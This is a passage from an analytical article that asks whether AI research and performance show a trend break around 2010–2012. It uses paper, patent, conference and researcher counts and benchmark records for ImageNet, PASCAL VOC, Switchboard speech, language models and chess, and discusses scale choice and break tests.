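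### Journal papers around 2009

Cockburn and colleagues give counts for twelve subjects in two three-year periods on either side of 2009, which allow a calculation of growth rates.

| Field and subject | Papers, 2004–2006 | Papers, 2013–2015 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | 1.8% |
| Learning, eleven other subjects | 2,903 | 5,092 | 6.4% |
| Robotics, computer science | 1,431 | 1,322 | −0.9% |
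| Robotics, eleven other subjects | 1,006 | 1,262 | 2.6% |
| Symbolic systems, computer science | 827 | 1,125 | 3.5% |
| Symbolic systems, eleven other subjects | 673 | 873 | 2.9% |
| All | 10,729 | 14,256 | 3.2% |

The total grew by only 3.2% a year, or about 4.2% if the 2015 figures stop in September, as the underlying database did. Growth up to 2005 was much faster, averaging at least 18% a year even if the dataset's starting figure of fewer than 100 papers in 1990 applies to each of the three fields separately. That rate is probably too high, because Web of Science generally holds abstracts and author keywords only from about 1991, so a keyword search finds few papers from 1990. Still, these journals show no sign that the volume of AI research grew faster around 2009.

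Learning papers rose modestly as a share of the total, from 63% in the earlier period to 68% in the later one. Most of the increase happened outside computer science, in subjects such as medicine and neurology, where their share rose from 63% to 70%. Within computer science, it rose from 63% to 65%.

The best evidence for a slope break near 2009 is the growth of learning papers in journals outside computer science. Cockburn and colleagues report that these more than doubled in seven years, which is at least 10% a year. The table gives 6.4% a year over a longer window, so much of the growth probably came late. The growth also came overwhelmingly from outside the United States. American researchers caught up only towards the end of the period, so a test on American papers alone would give a later date for the break.

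The count in computer science journals could have stayed flat while the field grew if researchers moved from journals to conferences and preprints. The dataset covers journal articles and books, but AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, including the AlexNet paper. Stanford HAI finds that conferences published 36.6% of AI papers in 2013.

### How counting creates false breaks

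What a series measures depends on its keyword list. The learning list of Cockburn and colleagues includes "neural networks" and "deep learning", but also "decision-making", which could easily match a study of patients or shoppers, and "logic theorist", the name of a 1950s program that proved theorems by symbolic rules. Computer vision is on their robotics list, and natural language processing is on their symbolic list.

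On these definitions, a paper like AlexNet could count as robotics. If it matched both the robotics and the learning lists, it would be excluded, because the researchers dropped papers that combined fields. Klinger and colleagues remarked on the treatment of computer vision, which they found to be one of the main uses of deep learning. The lists may also explain the odd result in the table that symbolic papers in computer science grew by 36% while learning papers grew by 18%, because they counted work on language and pattern recognition as symbolic, whatever method it used. They therefore probably understate the shift to learning within computer science, but they may overstate it in neurology, where learning papers rose by 258%, if the term "decision-making" brought in studies of the brain.

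Vocabulary also changes, and most keyword lists fit current usage. If a list finds 30% of the AI papers from one year and 90% of those from ten years later, the count grows 11.6% a year faster than the research did. Relabelling inflates growth too. A medical researcher who predicted a disease with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, would have called it statistics in 2005 but might call it machine learning today.

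To avoid choosing keywords by hand, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, extracted the terms that were unusually common in papers that authors had filed under four AI categories on arXiv. They then searched for those terms in the other categories. This is better than a handwritten list, but most of the vocabulary still comes from recent papers, since 94% of the AI papers they found date from after 2012.

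An analyst can measure the errors in an automatic count of AI papers by drawing a random sample of papers from each year, hiding the dates, and having experts judge which are about AI. Dividing each year's count by the share of AI papers it found corrects for missed papers, and false matches need a similar correction. Covering the early years, when errors are hardest to spot, matters more than the size of the sample.

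The threshold for including a paper affects counts as much as the choice of words does. In their 2018 study, Klinger and colleagues used an algorithm to identify topics in the text and score each paper on them, and they classified a paper as deep learning if it scored high enough on either of two topics. They counted about 15,000 papers with their main rule and only 1,604 with a stricter one, although samples of the two groups looked equally relevant to them.

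Paper counts also rise when databases expand their coverage. More than 55% of the papers at the 2017 NIPS conference were on arXiv, according to the same study. If the share had been 10% in 2010 (an invented figure), the number of NIPS papers on arXiv would have grown by 28% a year even if the conference had stayed the same size. Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, a broader catalogue of journals, conference papers and preprints. Its count of AI papers in computer science rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or 8.8% a year. Preprint sites and similar repositories supplied about 62,500 of the 2024 papers. Even if they supplied none in 2013, the count without them would still have grown by 6.1% a year.

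Databases differ in their counts of AI papers by far more than any plausible trend break. OpenAlex lists more AI papers for 2013 alone than Cockburn and colleagues found in Web of Science for a 26-year period.

### Why "most papers are recent" is weak evidence

Reports of a boom often say what share of all AI papers or patents is recent. Klinger and colleagues found that 94% of AI papers on arXiv appeared after 2012 and 60% after 2018, and WIPO found that more than half of AI inventions had been published since 2013. Such figures sound like evidence of a break, but steady growth produces them as well. If a series has grown at a constant rate for a long time, the share of its total that falls in the last *T* years is

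share = 1 − *e*^(−*rT*)

where *r* is the growth rate on the natural log scale. Growth of 15% a year puts half of any total in its last five years, whatever those years are.

The arXiv figures end in August 2020. If "after 2012" and "after 2018" include those two years, both shares match steady growth of about 40% a year. If they exclude them, the shares imply growth of roughly 45% and 75% a year, which would mean an acceleration in the late 2010s. Neither reading points to a break in 2012, but neither rules one out, because a total for all earlier years doesn't measure growth within them. Testing for a break requires the yearly counts.

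### AI's share of all papers

Dividing by all papers removes the growth of science and much of the growth of the database. The count of deep learning papers splits into two factors:

deep learning papers = all papers × deep learning's share

The 2018 figures from Klinger and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much of the growth in deep learning papers came from growth in all papers and how much from deep learning's rising share. Their dataset has about 131,000 papers, of which 15,600 concern deep learning. Deep learning's share was 3% before 2012 and 15% after, which implies about 34,000 papers in the earlier period and 97,000 in the later one. Deep learning papers therefore rose from about 1,000 to 14,600, a factor of 14, while the total number of papers grew 2.9-fold and the share grew fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, the rising share accounts for about 60% of the increase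 and the growth in all papers for 40%.

The volume is less reliable than the share because growth in volume reflects both new research and the spread of arXiv. The share could still be too high if deep learning researchers adopted arXiv faster than other computer scientists.

AI as a whole has also gained share. In the first half of 2020, 20% of all new papers on arXiv concerned AI. Klinger and colleagues found that the number of other papers had grown steadily since the 1990s, so a general surge in posting papers cannot explain the rise. In OpenAlex, AI made up 40.9% of computer science papers in 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the growth extends beyond computing, with AI's share of scientific output rising from less than 1% in 2010 to between 5.8% and 8.8%, depending on the field. AI's share therefore grew by at least 12% to 16% a year.

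The rise in AI's share and the shift towards deep learning both still appear with this change of measure. Their dates are less certain, because the average after 2012 will be higher than the average before it in any rising series, even one that rises smoothly from 1995. The OpenAlex figures start in 2013 and the natural science figures in 2010, so neither can be compared with an earlier trend.

Within AI, deep learning replaced other methods mainly as a share of papers. Klinger and colleagues found that topics in computer vision and language gained share, while topics close to symbolic AI lost it, and statistical methods other than deep learning declined slightly from the mid-2010s. Because the field was growing fast, a method's share could fall while its number of papers rose. In the journals Cockburn and colleagues examined, the number of symbolic papers rose by a third.

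Deep learning's share of computer science papers can rise because the mix of publishing countries changes, even if no country devotes more of its research to deep learning. In the 2018 study, China's share of deep learning papers was more than twice its share of other papers, and its degree of specialisation had barely changed since 2012. If Chinese researchers write a growing share of the world's computer science papers, deep learning's share will therefore rise. An analyst can test for this effect by computing deep learning's share within each country and averaging the results with fixed weights. Affiliation data may not be good enough to do this for recent years, however, since Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the AI papers from 2024.

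The series to test is the yearly log odds of deep learning's share from the 1980s onward, with fixed country weights and a correction for vocabulary. The raw data are available from OpenAlex, an open catalogue.

### Patents

Patents follow papers with a delay. WIPO reports eight papers for every invention in 2010 and three in 2016, so inventions grew about 18% a year faster than papers. Cockburn and colleagues found no clear divergence between learning, robotics and symbolic patents up to 2014, though learning patents may have accelerated in the last few years of that period. They noted that publication and examination take time, so a change in invention around 2012 could not have shown up fully in their data.

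AI patents are no easier to define than AI papers. Cockburn and colleagues found 7,347 patents using the US patent office's classes for artificial intelligence and robots, and 8,640 by searching titles for keywords. Only 2,372 patents, or 17% of all the patents found, appeared in both sets.

According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI patents granted worldwide rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, an average increase of 29% a year. China accounted for 74% of the 2024 total. Without China, growth was probably between 17% and 19% a year, assuming China held less than a fifth of the patents in 2010. Patent law differs between countries, so a worldwide total can accelerate just because the mix of patent offices changes.

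### Conference attendance

Conference attendance reflects interest in a field as well as the number of people working in it. An earlier peak came in the mid-1980s, during a commercial boom in expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. The main conferences then were the American AAAI and the international IJCAI, and the largest meetings drew several thousand people.

In 2025, attendance at the conferences that Stanford HAI tracks reached about 101,000.

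| Type of conference | Attendance in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML) | 45,420 | 45% |
| Computer vision (CVPR, ICCV) | 17,110 | 17% |
| Robotics (ICRA, IROS) | 15,010 | 15% |
| Language (ACL, EMNLP) | 12,570 | 12% |
| AI in general (AAAI, IJCAI) | 8,660 | 9% |
| Six smaller conferences | 2,370 | 2% |

NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) alone drew 26,380 people. AAAI and IJCAI, the leading conferences of the 1980s, drew 6,290 and 2,370. AAAI's figure is of the same order as the 1980s peak, and IJCAI's is probably below it. Attendance at these two conferences shows a boom, a long slump and a recovery, with no new phase after 2012. The growth in total attendance reflects the rise of machine learning conferences, which is again largely a change in composition. The conference on knowledge representation, a core subject of symbolic AI, drew 180 people.

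Attendance at AI conferences is far above any earlier level, but it is less clear whether it grew faster after 2012 than in any earlier period. Growth in the early 1980s was also very fast: AAAI held its first conference in 1980 and drew several thousand people within about five years. The Stanford HAI series starts in 2010, so it has only two observations before 2012 and cannot be used to compare the periods. A proper test would require attendance records for AAAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS from their first meetings.

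The choice of conferences affects total attendance, as the choice of keywords affects paper counts. ICLR began in 2013 and is now the second largest conference on the list, so part of the growth comes from adding a new event. Conferences that faded away are less likely to be on a list drawn up today. ICCV takes place only in odd-numbered years, which makes the total rise and fall.

Conferences moved online in 2020 and 2021, which let people attend without travelling and made attendance difficult to measure. Attendance at ICML spiked in 2021 for this reason. Those years are not comparable with the rest, so an analyst should drop them or add a term to the model that raises the level for those years only. Later figures also need care because Stanford HAI's totals combine online and in-person attendance.

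### How many AI researchers are there?

Estimates of the number of AI researchers depend on whether the analyst counts authors, job titles or doctorates. Stanford HAI uses data from the firm Zeki, which identifies people outside China by their papers, datasets, new models and other output. It counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The total for the 21 countries on its chart is about 523,000.

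In the United States 42% of the workforce holds a doctorate, compared with 18.5% in India. Counting only people with doctorates leaves about 93,000 in the United States and 9,000 in India, which increases the American lead from a factor of four to a factor of ten. Doctorate counts also lag behind events, because a student drawn to the field by AlexNet in 2012 would typically have graduated in 2017 or later. Counts based on job titles can change with fashion, since a company can quickly retitle its statisticians as machine learning engineers.

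The Zeki data begin in 2010, so they cannot show whether the number of researchers grew faster after that year than before. They may also understate early numbers and so overstate growth. If the firm starts from people active now and traces their careers backwards, its 2010 count omits anyone who left AI in 2011.

An analyst could build a longer series without a commercial database by counting the distinct authors each year in the proceedings of a fixed set of conferences, such as AAAI since 1980 and NeurIPS since 1987. This method avoids keywords, but the count would depend on how those conferences grow or decline, and it would rise if papers had more co-authors, even if the number of projects stayed the same. Counting each author as a fraction of a paper would correct for longer author lists, but the result would measure papers rather than people.

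## Image recognition and the choice of scale for benchmark scores

Benchmark scores measure what AI systems achieve, unlike publication and attendance counts, which measure research activity. Scores have a ceiling, so progress slows as systems approach it, and researchers then switch to a harder test. The result of a trend-break test therefore depends on how the analyst transforms the scores. The test also needs a benchmark that researchers used for years before and after the proposed break, and few benchmarks meet that condition.

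### Three scales for one score

Suppose a system answers correctly a share *a* of the time, so that its error rate is *e* = 1 − *a*. An analyst can chart the error in percentage points, take its logarithm, or use the log-odds of a correct answer:

log-odds = ln(*a*/*e*)

Cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% and cutting it from 2% to 1% are equal steps in percentage points, but in log-odds the first is 0.04 and the second is 0.70, almost 18 times as large. Log-odds better reflect how hard the two steps are, since the second removes half of all remaining mistakes. When errors are rare, the log-odds and the logarithm of the error rate change by almost the same amount. They differ for weak systems, and log-odds are the better choice for a score that starts near zero.

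On the wrong scale, steady progress can look like a break. If an error rate of 28% falls by 30% every year, it reaches 19.6%, 13.7%, 9.6% and 6.7% over four years. The logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line, but the yearly gains shrink from 8.4 to 2.9 percentage points, so a long enough series would fail a test for constant percentage-point gains.

Using log-odds also assumes that a perfect score is possible. PASCAL VOC was a yearly contest in recognising 20 kinds of object. In its object detection task, a program must find every object and draw a box around it. The main score is average precision, which rewards finding more objects and penalises false alarms. According to *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018), scores on the contest's 2007 images were levelling off at around 80 points out of 100, and the limit without extra training images seemed to be about 85. A rise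 from 70 to 80 is 0.54 in log-odds if the ceiling is 100 and 1.23 if it is 85. The analyst therefore has to choose a ceiling as well as a scale, and late in a benchmark's life the choice of ceiling can determine whether progress appears to slow.

### ImageNet's winners

The ImageNet contest gave its entrants about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among a program's five guesses, and the top-5 error is the share of answers that were incorrect. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists every entry up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winners of 2015 and 2017. The last three columns show the improvement on the previous result in the table.

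| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Percentage points | Logarithm of error | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 a year | 0.23 a year | 0.24 a year |

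In percentage points, the gain in AlexNet's year was nearly twice that of any other year. On the two logarithmic scales, it ranks third, behind 2014 and 2015.

An analyst can distinguish a jump from a change in slope by fitting a line to the 2012 to 2015 results and comparing its value in 2012 with the early trend extended by one year.

| | Percentage points | Logarithm of error | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
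| Improvement from 2010 to 2011 | 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Fitted improvement a year, 2012–2015 | 4.3 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 1.8 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Jump above the early trend in 2012 | 7.3 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Jump in years of later progress | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Chow *F* for a split after 2011 | 13.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The six image recognition results support a level break when scores are measured in points and a slope break when they are measured on logarithmic scales. In points, performance made a large jump in 2012 and then improved somewhat faster than before. On the logarithmic scales, the rate of improvement rose about fivefold, and the jump equals little more than half a year of progress at the later rate. A line that bends between the 2011 and 2012 contests, with no jump, fits the logarithmic data almost as well as one with a jump.

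The logarithmic scales are the better guide here, because a constant yearly gain in points would soon have taken the error below zero. They are less reliable at the end of the series, where labelling mistakes matter more. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. That rate is small compared with AlexNet's error but could account for about a seventh of SENet's. By then the contest had little left to measure, since ResNet had already beaten a trained person's error rate of about 5% in 2015, and the organisers ended the classification contest after 2017.

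None of the three *F* statistics reaches the 5% critical value, which is 19.0 for 2 and 2 degrees of freedom. Six results are too few to reject a single straight line on any scale.

### Two results before AlexNet

Only two ImageNet contests, those of 2010 and 2011, came before AlexNet. A line fits two points exactly, which leaves no scatter for estimating the uncertainty in its slope. If an analyst assumed the same scatter as in later years, the 95% interval for the early trend in log error would run from a 74% annual increase in error to a 52% annual decrease. That interval includes the later trend, a 40% annual decrease. No test can establish a pre-2012 slope from this contest on any scale.

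Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test images and estimated with 99.9% confidence that AlexNet's error was between 16.0% and 16.8%. This interval shows how precisely the contest measured one program on one set of images, but not how much the best result varies from year to year.

The early results also come from different tests. In 2011 the organisers added a task that required locating the object, so they changed 321 of the 1,000 categories, dropping ones such as "New Zealand beach" that were hard to locate. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with breeds of dog, which are hard to tell apart. If the first change made classification easier and the second made it harder, the figures overstate progress before AlexNet and understate AlexNet's gain. The Xerox group's error rose from 25.8% to 27.1% in 2012, which is consistent with a harder test, although an Amsterdam group's error fell from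 31.0% to 29.6%.

The field was also small, with eleven teams in 2010 and four in 2011, so the 2011 winner may have been further from the best result possible at the time. The early slope depends heavily on the choice of series. A University of Tokyo laboratory that entered all three contests cut its error from 44.6% to 36.0% and then to 26.2%, or about nine points a year, while the winning error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. Much of the laboratory's improvement was probably due to catching up with other groups.

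Finally, the early and later results come from different methods. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning system in 2010 or 2011, AlexNet was the only one in 2012, and by 2014 nearly all entries were deep networks. The contest results therefore don't show how fast deep networks were improving before 2012. Researchers had been training such networks on GPUs for several years by then, and if some of them had entered in 2011, part of the gain might have appeared a year earlier.

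Comparing the winner with the runner-up from the same year avoids most of these problems. Both were tested on the same images and categories, so the gap between them does not depend on changes in the test.

| Year | Winner's error | Runner-up's error | Winner's error lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 33.6% | 16% |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 31.0% | 17% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 26.2% | 37% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 13.0% | 9% |
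| 2014 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 9% |

AlexNet's margin was more than twice that of any other winner in relative terms and nearly twice in absolute terms (9.8 points against 5.4). The next three entries in 2012 scored within a point of one another, which suggests that the older methods had reached similar limits. Once other teams adopted deep networks, margins became smaller than they had been before AlexNet.

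### Measuring the jump in years

AI Impacts has another way to judge a jump, which is to ask how many years of progress at the earlier rate it was worth. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation:

years ahead = (new value − last value) / earlier rate of progress − years since the last value

If the last record was 600 units and progress had been two units a year, a new record of 800 five years later represents 100 years of progress and came 95 years early. The 95 years is *d*/*g* in the break equation from the first section, the jump in level divided by the earlier slope. AI Impacts calculates the earlier rate from the first and last points of the previous trend instead of fitting a line, and it requires at least two earlier points. It calls a jump of ten years or more a substantial discontinuity and one of a hundred years or more a large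 discontinuity.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies this to the contests of 2010 to 2012. AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend on the error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal (one divided by the error rate), all below the ten-year threshold. The error rate fell by 9.4 points, which would have taken 3.9 years at the previous rate of 2.4 points a year. Subtracting the one year that had passed leaves about three. Log-odds also give about four years.

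The threshold is harder to reach on some scales than on others. To be ten years ahead, AlexNet needed 11 years' worth of progress in one year. That required an error of 13.3% on the reciprocal scale and 9.7% on the logarithmic scale. In percentage points it required an error of −0.6%, so no program could have reached the threshold.

The result also depends heavily on the two early points. If the 2010 winner had had an error rate of 27.2% instead of 28.2%, AlexNet would have been ten years ahead on the reciprocal scale. Extending the older methods' trend to 2012 is another reasonable choice, and it changes the conclusion. The best 2012 entry that used those methods had an error rate of 26.2%, so they improved by only one point a year from 2010 to 2012. Against that trend, AlexNet was 9.8 years ahead in points, nearly 13 on the logarithm of the error and 17 on the reciprocal. The dog breeds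 make this comparison unfair to the older methods, but the estimates range from three years to 17, so the early data constrain the answer very little.

AI Impacts calls the shape of the trend before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous", so its failure to show a discontinuity is best not read as evidence that progress was continuous. The fixed ten-year threshold also suits slow-moving technologies better than fast ones. A field improving at ImageNet's later rate would need to cut its error about 170-fold beyond the trend to meet it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 technology trends, in areas such as ships, bridges and explosives, and found a substantial discontinuity in 20 of them, but the researchers picked trends that they suspected of having one.

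Sevilla and colleagues also doubt that AlexNet was special because, they write, drastic improvements are not rare in machine learning, even among the large models that preceded it. But the image records they cite come from deep networks of 2010 to 2012. The records don't show that such jumps were common in the 1990s or 2000s, so they don't count against a break around 2010 to 2012.

### Image datasets that cross the date

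PASCAL VOC ran from 2005 to 2012, so it covers the years that ImageNet lacks. *Low-Power Computer Vision* (2019) reports that average precision rose from 0.65 to 0.82 in classification and from 0.28 to 0.41 in detection, but it gives the period as "2009 - 2005", so the number of years is uncertain. Detection improved by 0.58 in log-odds, which is 0.19 a year if the rise took place from 2009 to 2012, or 0.08 a year if it took place from 2005 to 2012.

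Researchers kept using the images after the contest closed. By 2018, according to *Recent Advances in Object Detection*, the best detectors had just passed 80 points on the 2012 set. If the earlier score of 0.41 belongs to the final contest, log-odds rose by 1.75 in six years, or 0.29 a year, which is 1.5 to 3.5 times the earlier rate. Some later systems trained on far larger collections of images, so part of the gain came from the additional data. Two end points also cannot show when the rate changed. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) charts detection accuracy on the 2007 and 2012 images from 2008 to 2018. Reading the values off that chart point by point would give a better series for testing for a break than ImageNet's.

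A break in object detection scores would probably not date to 2012, because their largest recorded jump came in 2014, two years after the largest jump in classification. ImageNet added a detection task in 2013, and that year's winner still relied mainly on hand-designed features, with a deep network to rescore the results. In 2014 the winning score rose from 22.6 to 43.9 points, or 0.99 in log-odds, a larger gain than in any year of the classification contest. The organisers had enlarged the training set in between, and the 2014 winner also used outside data. Russakovsky and colleagues retrained the 2013 winner's system on the larger set, and its score rose by only 3.7 points. They attribute most of the 2014 rise to better algorithms.

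MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, has a long record on both sides of 2010, but by then the best programs already misread fewer than 1% of its 10,000 test digits. At an error rate of 0.5%, a program misreads 50 digits, and chance alone moves that count by about seven in either direction. Lowering the record to 0.4% counts as a reduction of a fifth on a logarithmic scale but is a difference of only ten digits. Sevilla and colleagues describe the deep network records of 2010 and 2011 as substantial improvements but give no error rates, so it is unclear from their account whether records fell faster after 2010 than before.

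CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, dates from 2009, which, as with ImageNet, is too late to give a trend before 2010. Caltech 101, from 2004, and Caltech 256, from 2007, start early enough, but they are small, and researchers usually trained on only 15 to 30 images per category in Caltech 101. AlexNet's creators attributed the earlier failures of neural networks partly to a shortage of labelled data, so datasets this small would tend to hide or delay the effect of deep learning. An analyst would also have to separate systems trained only on the dataset itself from those first trained on ImageNet.

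### A jump, a change in slope, or neither

For image classification, "neither" is the hardest position to defend, even though no formal test rejects it, because at least the methods teams used changed in 2012. That year AlexNet beat programs tested on the same images by a margin unprecedented in the contest, and almost every other team then adopted its method.

Whether image recognition scores show a jump or a change in slope in 2012 depends on the scale, and the logarithmic scales support a change in slope. On those scales, AlexNet's gain was about as large as the gain in each of the next three years, whereas a one-off jump would have been followed by slower progress. Detection scores from before and after 2012 also suggest that improvement became faster. The size of the change remains unknown because the evidence for the earlier pace is poor, though the evidence for the later pace is good.

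Researchers could get better data by retraining the winning systems of 2010 and 2011 on the 2012 images, which the contest kept unchanged through 2014, and doing the same with recognition methods from the early 2000s. This would give an earlier trend on a single test, with enough points to estimate its slope.

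## Speech, language, games and protein structure

ImageNet began too late to show the pace of progress before deep learning. But by 2010, researchers had been scoring speech recognisers, translation systems, chess and Go programs, and protein structure predictions for years or decades. Those scores show more clearly when each field sped up.

### The pace before deep learning

Grace (2013) collected such records in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* just as neural networks were beginning to spread, so most of the data come from before then.

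| Domain | Typical pace | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 50 rating points a year | four decades |
| Go programs | one handicap stone a year | three decades |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | two decades |
| Satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% faster a year | 2007–2011 |
| Mixed integer programming (a kind of optimisation) | speed doubled each year on some problems | 1990s and 2000s |

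Grace also covered machine learning and physics simulation. In physics simulation, software contributed about half of the gains. Across the domains, better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware. Progress was jumpy from year to year but fairly smooth over several years.

In machine learning, Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, though progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that the performance of vision and language software tended to level off well below human ability. Roger Moore, a speech researcher, argued in 2012 that error rates for conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20–50%.

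### Speech

The standard measure of speech recognition accuracy is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The best-studied test is Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reviews the test's history, and the table adds later records.

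| Year | System | Test | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Older statistical method | early Switchboard | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 2000 test | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 2004 evaluation | 15.2% |
| 2013 | Best of several early deep networks | 2000 test | 12.6% |
| 2014 | IBM | 2000 test | 10.4% |
| 2015 | IBM | 2000 test | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 2000 test | 5.8% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 2000 test | 5.1% |
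| 2022 | Best published result | 2000 test | 4.3% |

This history contradicts the common story that the error rate was stuck at 24% for more than a decade until Microsoft's deep network of 2011. The 24% figure almost certainly comes from Microsoft's own comparison system. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) reports an error rate of 23.6% on the 2000 test for a conventional system and 17.0% for a deep network trained on the same 309 hours of speech. This is a fair comparison of two methods, but Cambridge had reached 19.3% on that test eleven years earlier with a more elaborate system, so the record fell by much less than the 6.6 points between Microsoft's two systems.

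Progress still slowed between 2004 and 2013. The error rate fell about 11% a year from 1995 to 2004, 2% a year from 2004 to 2013 and 20% a year from 2013 to 2017. The first two figures mix different tests, but the 2000 test alone gives a similar contrast, with the error rate falling 3% a year from 2000 to 2013.

Deep networks at first only made up for the slow years in speech recognition after 2004. If the error rate had kept falling by about 6% a year, as it did between 2000 and 2004, it would have reached 7.9% in 2015. IBM's system scored 8.0% that year. The best error rate fell below the old trend only after 2015. That trend is uncertain because it is based on two results from different tests, so a test for a slope break depends heavily on whether the analyst treats the decade after 2004 as the normal pace or as a lull.

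*Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) notes that researchers had introduced neural networks for speech recognition more than 20 years earlier, but the best systems did not use them as a standard component until much later. More data also contributed to the gains. IBM trained its 2015 system on nearly 2,000 hours of speech, and Saon and colleagues listed larger models trained on more data first among the reasons for its success.

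The later part of the record is hard to interpret because it approaches human performance, which is uncertain. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports an error rate of 5.9% for professional transcribers and 5.8% for the paper's own system, a difference of about 21 words on the 2000 test, which has about 21,400 words. An older human estimate of 4% traces back to a "personal communication", and *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) cites an IBM measurement of 5.1%. Microsoft matched that figure in August 2017, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record*.

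Since then the error rate has fallen only about 3% a year. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) points out that most speakers in the test also appear in the training data, so even the recent scores may overstate how accurate the systems are. The slowdown is probably due more to the limits of the test than to slower progress in speech recognition.

### Language

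Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word. A perplexity of 100 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Its base-2 logarithm, in bits per word, is the better scale for a trend test.

Language models are usually tested on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. A standard model from the 1990s, which predicts each word from the four before it, has a perplexity of about 141, or 7.1 bits per word. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from all earlier words, had lowered this to about 125 by 2012. Larger recurrent networks reached 78 in 2014 and 57 in 2017.

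| Period | Change in perplexity | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s method to 2012 | 141 to 125 | 0.2 bits in total |
| 2012 to 2014 | 125 to 78 | 0.3 bits a year |
| 2014 to 2017 | 78 to 57 | 0.15 bits a year |

The gain from 2012 to 2014 was more than three times as large as the gap between the 1990s method and the first recurrent networks. This suggests a break between 2012 and 2014, but the comparison covers only single models, and combinations of older methods scored better than 141. Estimating the earlier slope would require the best combined score for each year since the 1990s.

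Xiong and colleagues compared language models more cleanly, using transcripts of phone calls. Their older model, based on counts of short word sequences, had a perplexity of 69.4. Adding neural models reduced this to 50.5, a gain of 0.46 bits. In the same system, the word error rate on Switchboard fell from 8.6% to 6.6%, so better language modelling accounted for some of the progress in speech recognition.

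Researchers usually score machine translation with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Grace found that most groups that entered official US evaluations in both 2008 and 2009 improved their scores. Davis recalled that one system scored 37 and a rival scored 35, and that an expert colleague said two points were very hard to gain.

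The best-known test spanning the arrival of neural translation is the 2014 English–French benchmark. The Seq2Seq network scored 34.8 in 2014, above a standard older system at 33.3 but below the best older system at 37.0. Neural systems took the record in 2015 with 37.5, and Google's 2016 system scored about 41. As in speech recognition, networks beat a plain baseline first and the best hand-tuned systems a year or more later. The test has no scores from before 2014, so it dates the change of method but provides no earlier trend for comparison.

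Some areas of language processing improved quickly before then. Grace lists the accuracy of parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, as 60–77% in 1989, 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. Accuracy rose far more in the first three years than in the next sixteen, although the scores are not strictly comparable. An analyst who started the series in 1989 would find a slowdown in the early 1990s.

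### Chess

Chess has the longest record. Programs receive Elo ratings, which depend only on results against other players. If one program's rating is *D* points above another's, its expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware, recorded gains of 50 rating points a year between 1985 and 2007. A 50-point lead gives an expected score of 57%, counting a draw as half a win. Grace cites a 1994 estimate of about 40 points a year since 1960. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the association's ratings from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress.

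The largest deviation was in 2008, when the top rating jumped four years ahead of the trend. This is close to 2010 but had nothing to do with deep learning. A new version of the program Rybka took the lead in the same year that the association moved to faster computers, and Grace notes that the average program on the list gained 120 points at that time. The trend is 50 points a year, so the jump was a gain of about 250 points, made up of the usual 50 plus four more years' worth. Subtracting the 120 leaves 130 points, which is less than two years ahead of the trend.

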